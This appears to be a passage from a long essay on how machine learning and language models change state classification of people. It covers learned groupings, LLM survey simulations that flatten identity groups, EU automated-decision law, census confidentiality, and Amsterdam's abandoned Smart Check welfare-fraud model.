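The imaginary town's model distinguished three household types because the application form offered three. A newer system could ignore the form and use payment records, phone data and old letters to sort similar households into thousands of small groups that no official has named. Scott described officials who forced people into a few crude categories because they could not handle more detail. Computers can handle far more, so his account may describe a limitation that governments no longer have.

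### Groups without names

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade accept part of this objection. They use "high-tech modernism" to mean the application of machine learning to social, economic and political life, in contrast to the high modernism of Scott's planners. Both kinds of modernism classify people from above, but machine learning "does not strip away nearly as much information" as a paper bureaucracy. Netflix, for example, places each viewer in one of more than two thousand "microcommunities". A viewer who starts watching different films moves to another, and could in principle cause the software to create a new category.

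The drawback is that people cannot see these groups. Someone who knows her official race or caste can accept it, dispute it or organise around it, and the looping effects Hacking described depend on that knowledge. Few people will campaign for a microcommunity they have never heard of. The software still adjusts to people's behaviour, but they don't know they are influencing it.

Farrell and Fourcade illustrate the change with American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged borrowers by race, gender or marital status, or refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders began to score individuals. Rejected borrowers now had individual scores and no obvious group to protest with. Machine learning later added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of the borrower's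 phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persist under these methods but are harder to see and contest.

They are right about the individual borrower, but outsiders can still detect some of the disparities. American mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, so researchers could compare how lending models affect Black and white applicants. That rule does not cover small loans made through a phone app. Outsiders can challenge a learned grouping more easily when they can compare it with an official category.

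Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, make a stronger claim about what governments lose when they move from statistics to AI. They describe three shifts:

- from variables to patterns, because a model can form its own groupings instead of starting with a defined attribute such as age or race;
- from rules to associations, because it learns from examples instead of following written instructions;
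- from surveys to sensors, because phones, cameras and websites record people continuously without asking them anything.

The first shift matters most for official categories. A statistician who studies race has to define it, and critics can attack the definition. A neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, combines raw data into features that nobody specified. Race may then appear only as what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, a set of overlapping similarities with no single trait in common. Törnberg and colleagues give the example of an Amazon hiring program that detected applicants' gender from subtle cues and rejected women, even though the company had removed gender from the data. They argue that AI "uproots the very foundation of politics" because nobody can delete or debate a category that has no column in the data.

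That conclusion goes too far. The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost did not use race either, but researchers found the disparity by comparing its scores with patients' recorded race. Describing Amazon's problem also requires the categories "man" and "woman". Törnberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the two ways of governing coexist. They cite research on Norway's tax administration, where existing laws, databases and ways of working made AI difficult to introduce.

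Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon had made a similar argument about government in *Learning Like a State* (2020). They describe a "dataist state", which treats society as flows of data and considers it well governed when events match the state's predictions. Such a state no longer has to flatten society to make it legible, because categories emerge from regularities in the data. It also pays less attention to whole people than to slices of their lives, such as hospital visits, police stops and commuting trips.

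The planners of Brasília decided in advance where people would live, work and shop, and built the streets to fit. By contrast, Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed a district in Toronto where sensors would help reassign streets to bicycles, pedestrians or priority vehicles as needs changed. The company later abandoned the plan. In another example, city health inspectors worked with Google on a pilot that used residents' searches about food poisoning symptoms to choose which restaurants to inspect.

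Categories learned from data still depend on what someone decided to collect. Italian officials experimented with an "income meter" that compared people's recorded spending with their declared income. It could expose a shopkeeper who hid cash income from the tax office, but not a billionaire with an offshore trust, whose spending would never exceed a large declared income. The officials' choice of records determined who could become a suspect, without their needing to define a class of suspects in advance.

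### Using language models to restore context

Another reply to Scott is that language models can work with written accounts that do not fit in a table. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these models to make cultural context legible at scale. The proposal draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", an account that explains what an action means to the people involved. A thin description records only the action or a number.

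One example from Kommers and colleagues is the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific, where people once crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the trades would make little sense without an explanation of the status these objects conferred. Anthropologists can write such explanations, but no government could employ enough of them to describe a whole population. Kommers and colleagues suggest that language models, working with human experts, could do part of this work.

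In the imaginary town, a language model could read the caseworker's notes and the grandmother's letters and record in her file that she had moved because her landlords sold their properties. The file would then simplify her situation less, but only if somebody had written the reason down, and much of what Scott called mētis is never written down.

Kommers and colleagues warn that a system built on their proposal might apply one culture's standards everywhere while appearing to respect differences, which would make the standardisation harder to notice. A government able to read personal writing at this scale could also search it for dissent. They concede that powerful institutions would probably not use the technology well without political change.

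### What a model does with an identity label

The proposal depends on a language model being able to add detail that an official category leaves out. Researchers can test part of this by giving a model the category and comparing its answers with those of real people. Some companies already sell simulated survey respondents of this kind because they cost less than human ones.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and used nine open questions. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 responses from each model and 100 from members of the group. They also asked outsiders to answer as if they were members. They ran the models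 in the summer of 2023.

The models' answers often resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the group's own answers. When asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, the models showed this pattern in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Each comparison used one of the four models and one of six measures of similarity. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The pattern did not appear in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

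Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their identity online, so text that names a group often comes from people outside it. Using names instead of group labels in prompts partly helped. Prompts with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than prompts that said "Black man" did.

The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When asked about being non-binary, they often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who used both "he" and "they". The researchers tried to increase variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

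Wang and colleagues blame the problem on a training method that rewards models for producing likely text. Their explanation is incomplete, because a model that had learned its training text perfectly would reproduce rare opinions about as often as they appear in that text. Later training that steers models towards preferred answers may matter more, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the problem in the GPT models. Their prediction that newer models would not easily overcome the problem has held up well.

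In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Bang, Kim and Min gave three newer models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. Answers from the most extreme model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, varied only 41 percent as widely within each party as those of real party members. That model answered all the questions at once, which may have made it more consistent, but the two smaller models answered them separately and showed the same pattern.

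European data show the same pattern. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of a real person, across 28 countries. In the two somewhat older models they tested, the profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in answers as it did among people. The simulated answers were close to the typical answers for that profile, but their correlation with the actual person's answers was at most 0.28.

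Demographic labels can also push simulated answers in the wrong direction. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. With GPT-6-sol, all of them chose the same side of a question about work and family, while 61 percent of real respondents chose that side. When the survey found that one group supported a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. The labels did narrow the average gap with the real results from 41 percentage points to 30, so they carried some information, but they were a poor guide to which groups would disagree.

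*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. For three of the four kinds of group comparison tested, simulated respondents anticipated which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction. But they also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, whereas researchers observed a small difference in the opposite direction. A model may reproduce many real differences between groups and still predict a false one for a particular question.

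Bang and colleagues made a simulated population more realistic by giving each member random but stable departures from the party line. This recovered much of the variety found among real people without using any individual's answers. The method may help with statistical use, but not with administrative use, because the invented departures provide no information about any named person.

Describing that person requires information about her. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such information helps. In the latest version, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how 1,052 American adults had answered a national survey, and varied the information they gave it about each person.

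| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interviews helped much more. Together, interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between label-based simulations and real people on eight measures of distortion, though none of the distortions disappeared. This is good evidence that flattening depends partly on the information a model is given. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that the flattening comes from treating identity as a fixed attribute, even though a person's behaviour changes with the situation, and more detail may not solve that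 problem.

The interviews covered people's childhoods, families, health and experiences of arrest. If the imaginary town required one from each of its 10,000 households, residents would spend 20,000 hours answering. Park and colleagues found that using a random fifth of each transcript was almost as accurate, so perhaps 4,000 hours would be enough. The grandmother would have a much fairer description in her file, but the housing office would also know far more about her life than its old form had asked. Scott's officials had to simplify people to make them legible, but a language model could simplify them less and make them even more legible.

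### Turning a learned group into an official status

Netflix can act on two thousand groups directly by showing each one different films. A benefits office usually has fewer options. Its rules define who is eligible, its payment system requires an amount or a refusal, and no statute specifies how to treat households in, for example, group 1,437. Before the office can act, somebody has to translate membership of that group into a status that the law or the office's procedures recognise.

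Suppose the imaginary town adopts a model that reads every document the town holds and gives each of the 10,000 households its own score. The inspectors can still visit only 400, so the town sets the threshold at 0.62. Households scoring 0.63 and 0.97 are both flagged, while one scoring 0.61 is not, although its circumstances may be almost identical to those of the household at 0.63. The inspectors' list shows only whether each household was flagged, even if the model drew thousands of distinctions between them.

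Official categories usually shape the model's training as well. The town's model may contain groupings that nobody expected, but they are there because they help predict whether an inspector would mark a household "overpaid" or "correct". Unsupervised learning finds clusters without such labels, so it can leave official categories out of the training, but the town must still decide what each cluster means for a household's benefit.

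Fourcade and Gordon think states no longer have to simplify society, but they write that life's complexities must still fit "analytical categories imposed by the state, whether blunt or precise" to count in an automated decision. They also expect governments to use finer measurements mainly for means-testing, which decides who is poor enough to receive help.

The proposal for thick description involves the same translation. Kommers and colleagues want a language model to devise a coding scheme suited to each situation and then apply it, for instance by scoring a behaviour from 0 ("not present") to 3 ("highly present"). The grandmother's two evictions might become a 2 for unstable housing. A scheme written for her situation would probably be better than a count of moves, but the score would no longer show that the landlords had caused the moves. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that it remains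 to be shown whether computer systems can act on thick descriptions without erasing their complexity.

Some decisions preserve more detail than a yes or no. Health inspectors can work down a ranked list of restaurants, and a restaurant's legal status doesn't change unless they find a violation. A benefit can rise or fall by small amounts. Spain's public employment service, according to Törnberg and colleagues, uses AI to calculate unemployment benefits and to allocate interviews, job offers and training courses. A caseworker who reads the grandmother's full file might also use discretion, if the rules allow it. But other decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a voter stays on the roll or a Danish tenant keeps her lease.

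The objection therefore applies more to how computers describe people than to how states treat them. Machine learning can postpone simplification from the application form to the decision, which may help people because a decision based on more information can be more accurate. But the law still attaches benefits and penalties to official categories.

The remaining category can also give people something to contest. A voter cannot prove that a model put her in the wrong cluster, but she can prove her citizenship with a naturalisation certificate, because the law defines "citizen" independently of the model. "High risk" may be defined only as a score above a threshold, and then no certificate can disprove it. Farrell and Fourcade's concern about hidden groupings is most serious when an agency penalises people for a status defined only by a score.

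Such secrecy can also arise without machine learning. Fourcade and Gordon recount how a new budget tool in Idaho cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people. It took four years and a class action with four thousand plaintiffs to discover that the cause was a series of gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet.

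## Ways to limit the force of a classification

The disabled people in Idaho had to sue, but governments can limit in advance what a classification does to people. They can restrict who may use a record, improve the categories on the form, give people rights against a decision, and let those affected help plan a system. They can also decide not to use a system.

### Keeping statistics apart from decisions

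American law lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics, and an employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years. The bureau can publish how many people in a county were born abroad, but it can't give an immigration agent their names.

A similar rule was in force in 1940, when the census recorded "Japanese" as a race. Congress suspended it in March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary release individual census records, as the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer explain in their history of the subject. They also found that the Census Bureau had helped to lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

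In August 1943, while investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau released the information seven days later. It afterwards denied releasing data about individuals, and researchers argued over the matter for decades until Anderson and Seltzer found the documents. In Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, Seltzer takes the quick reply as a sign that the bureau had handled such requests before. That is plausible, but the speed doesn't prove it, since the bureau might have answered a wartime request from the Secret Service quickly anyway.

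When the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast in 1942, it used census tables that contained no names. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that the tables revealed nobody's identity but showed which blocks had many Japanese American residents. The confidentiality rule protected individuals' identities but did not stop the army from using the tables to locate a group.

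Anderson and Seltzer do not think the bureau broke the law in 1943, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. This makes the episode more worrying for anyone who relies on the law to protect census answers, because Congress changed the rules after people had answered the 1940 census and could no longer withdraw their answers. The wartime provision expired in 1947.

Since 2025 the federal government has been removing barriers between other agencies' records. *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump signed on March 20, requires agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, and to let agencies share and combine those records to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had thirty days to withdraw or change any guidance that prevented this. The order also requires "unfettered access" to data from every state programme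 that receives federal money, even when an outside company stores the data.

Linked records can serve the order's stated purpose. A state may never find out from its own files that it is paying unemployment benefits to someone with a job in another state. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, objects that the order goes against good data security practice and helps the government deport people. Both points can be right, because a file that an agency opens to look for fraud may also contain the address an immigration officer wants.

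The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so it does not override the census rule, but it weakens the internal guidance that often determines which officials may open which files. A newer statute may also override limits in an older one. In the SAVE case, the Supreme Court's majority thought a 1996 immigration law had probably done so for limits on sharing Social Security records.

An agency can protect records more reliably by deleting them, as LinkedIn does with its estimates of members' race. A statistics office could likewise destroy the link between names and answers after checking the answers. But it could then no longer follow people from one census to the next, which the Census Bureau does to fill in missing answers.

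### Better categories and what they cost

To make a category more accurate, officials have to change the form, not just limit sharing. In the imaginary town, adding one box took the grandmother off the list of suspects. Real forms have improved by letting people classify themselves, give several answers or choose from a longer list.

These changes help statisticians more than they help officials who have to apply a rule to one person. The seven categories of the 2024 standard, plus "some other race", allow 255 combinations of answers. No agency will write 255 rules, so somebody has to convert the answers back into a few classes. Self-identification also becomes less reliable when an answer brings a reward, as the growth of the listed castes in Punjab suggests. Officials then start asking for proof and again decide how each person is classified.

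Finer categories can also expose people. In 2004 it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security 2000 census figures on people of Arab ancestry by zip code. The bureau could supply these figures only because it had asked about ancestry instead of recording these people simply as white. The new Middle Eastern or North African category would help researchers who study health or discrimination in this population, but it would also make similar figures easier to produce.

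More detailed categories also make groups smaller. Suppose the imaginary town wants to check its model's errors by 26 ethnic origins, five age bands and the sex of the applicant. That makes 260 groups with an average of 38 households each, and because some origins are rare, many groups would contain one household or none. A published table could then reveal facts about particular families. The groups would also be too small to audit. An auditor needs about 250 households in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 15 and 25 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance.

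The U.S. Census Bureau deals with this conflict by limiting the detail it publishes and keeping the rest for approved researchers. According to the bureau's own history of its confidentiality rules, a Disclosure Review Board oversees releases, and researchers have been able to use confidential economic records at secure sites since 1994. The town could similarly let an auditor examine detailed categories without publishing them. But it would still hold the detailed list, and residents would have to trust that no later government would open it for another purpose.

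### Rights against automated decisions

European law gives people some protection when decisions are made about them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions made by a computer without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human review and contest the result.

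The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to leave an easy way around it. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company might have had to explain the refusal, because the lender did not know the formula and SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anyone.

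It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a model like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials used that model to select families for review, but a family's debt resulted from what an official concluded about its receipts.

The value of human review also varies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9 percent by considering each family's situation and the model's known limits. By contrast, the doctors who reviewed the hospital software's list of patients corrected only a small part of its bias. A right that people have to invoke also doesn't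 help those who never respond, such as the 40 households that didn't answer the imaginary town's letter.

The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. The governments settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two agree on a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

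The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that use biometric data, such as an image of a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop could not lawfully use a program like FairFace to sort its customers by race. The ban makes exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired collections of images and for some police work. The Act also exempts systems that developers create and use only for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The ban does not cover estimating race from a surname and address, because neither is biometric, though privacy law may still restrict it.

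Other uses count as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. Developers of these systems must check the training data, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. In July 2026, however, lawmakers postponed these duties to the dates set in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because the technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

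| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race and other sensitive traits from biometric data | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | August 2, 2030 |

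National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause. But it is a long pause for people whom public agencies score, because an agency that introduces a fraud model before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the model's design.

Neither law deals directly with the size of the penalty. Article 22 would not have stopped Dutch officials from reclaiming a whole year's benefit over one missing receipt, and Danish tenants can lose their leases without any software. A database check like SAVE probably would not count as AI under the Act, because it follows rules that people wrote.

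### Consulting the people affected

Agencies often hold public meetings before they adopt a system. Pandey and Saxena examined what happened to the public's input in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They read 22 documents, including contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances, and compared the official ones with what community groups had said elsewhere. They conclude that agencies record only the input that fits categories they chose in advance. They call this the "legibility trap", borrowing from Scott.

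Allegheny County wrote that it had made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about its child welfare model. It named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants. None of the documents show that the families whose data the model uses took part. The county recorded a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data. Researchers had heard affected families object that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the county did not record this objection.

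Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 without consulting the public or the city council. The council voted to extend the contract in September 2020, after years of protest. One organiser, Tawana Petty, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated this objection as one preference about public safety, to be weighed against the preferences of crime victims. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology, but the police can bypass it in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

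The Detroit case does not support the theory as well as Pandey and Saxena suggest. Their source for the hearing is a local radio station's report, which quotes Petty directly, and they list opposition to the contract as documented. People who ask a council to end a contract are asking it to stop using the system. The council heard them and voted the other way, so the opponents' main problem was that they lacked the votes.

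Oakland had stronger rules. In 2016, after residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. The council must now consider the commission's advice before it approves any surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four differences from the other cases:

- the power to refuse was written into law before any particular dispute;
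- the commission was independent of the police;
- the city had to justify the technology, instead of residents having to prove it harmful;
- the police had to report on its use every year.

The rules still had to be enforced. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents that the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, so it struggled to get information from city departments. Its advice was not binding, because the elected council made the final decision.

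Three American cases cannot show that these conditions caused the better result. Oakland also had experienced campaigners with legal expertise, who might have restrained the police even under weaker rules. The study still makes a good case that consultation changes little unless somebody outside the agency can delay or refuse a system.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is another test of that idea. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of errors and save €2.4 million a year. In autumn 2021 it presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others.

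*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that the city should abandon it. The council argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

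As Pandey and Saxena would predict, officials accepted advice that improved the model and rejected advice that would have ended it. The officials already had the objection in writing, and a better record of the consultation would have made no difference because the council had no power to stop the project.

The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also tried to avoid postcodes and other likely proxies. If an application scored above 0.56, investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

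The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the following figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
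| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. Judging by the figures, the investigators thought about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones needed investigating. When two groups differ in this way, no model that wrongly flags anyone can make all four measures equal for both. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The investigators' judgement may have been biased, and none of the four measures would reveal that.

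The developers then adjusted the training data, giving less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more weight to cases of those who had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

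The results did not last when the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in 2023, this time with real consequences. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at finding applications with errors. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

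Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22 percent difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men, a gap that could easily arise by luck. But the city had promised to show that the model was fair before using it more widely, and it could not do so. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

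Ending Smart Check spared later applicants a model that did not work, but it did not reduce investigators' powers. The city had already spent an estimated €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, who its own analysis had found were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that ending the project was also a decision to return to a biased process.

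Some critics would rather change the system's purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud than to predict it. A model used to find unclaimed benefits can make mistakes too, but a letter sent to the wrong person does much less harm than a visit from an investigator.

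### The case for keeping categories

Smart Check did not use nationality or gender, yet it treated people of different nationalities and genders differently. Amsterdam found this out because it could still look up each applicant's nationality and gender in its own records. Without those records, the city could not have checked whether the model was as neutral as it appeared, or learned that its caseworkers were biased.

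The city missed a disparity because it did not compare applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports made that comparison and found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the attempt to remove the nationality bias had made this worse.

The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary town. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 households are immigrant families, and they receive 100 of the 160 wrongful flags. The model wrongly flags 5 percent of immigrant households and 0.75 percent of the others. If the town deletes its record of who is an immigrant, it can calculate only the overall rate of 1.6 percent. Immigrant families are still nearly seven times as likely to face a needless investigation, but they can no longer use the town's figures to prove it.

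There is a strong argument against treating the deletion of a category from official records as a cure for discrimination. Landlords, police officers and employers can still classify people by their faces, names or accents when a database has no column for race. If officials remove the column, the unequal treatment may continue without the records that would show it.

The opposing argument, which supporters of France's restrictions on ethnic statistics also make, is that the evidence can be used against the people it describes, as the wartime registers of Jews were. In a less extreme case, the Dutch tax authority used nationality data to discriminate, though the same data could have revealed discrimination. No audit can guarantee that a later government will behave better. The danger is greatest with a permanent register that covers everyone by name, and much smaller with a sample survey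 or a temporary file that auditors delete.

EU lawmakers largely accepted the case for keeping categories when they amended the AI Act in 2026, calling the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest". The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to look for bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from outside parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

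These conditions separate statistics from decisions in practice, but they could hinder good audits. In Amsterdam, the bias seemed to be gone before the pilot and then returned in another form. An agency that had deleted its data on ethnicity after the first correction would have had to collect them again to notice the new bias. Amsterdam did not need the new permission, because nationality and gender are not among the legally sensitive categories. The ban on outside access also makes independent checks harder. Lighthouse Reports got around a similar restriction by designing tests that the city ran on its own computers, but it had to trust the totals it received, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

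The extended permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. The permission also does not provide data that nobody has collected. A French agency that wanted to compare ethnic groups would first have to ask people about their origins or estimate them.

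If the Census Bureau stops asking about race in 2030, the census tables that American auditors use to estimate race from surnames and addresses will go out of date. The sample surveys that might replace them include too few people to describe rare surnames or small neighbourhoods.
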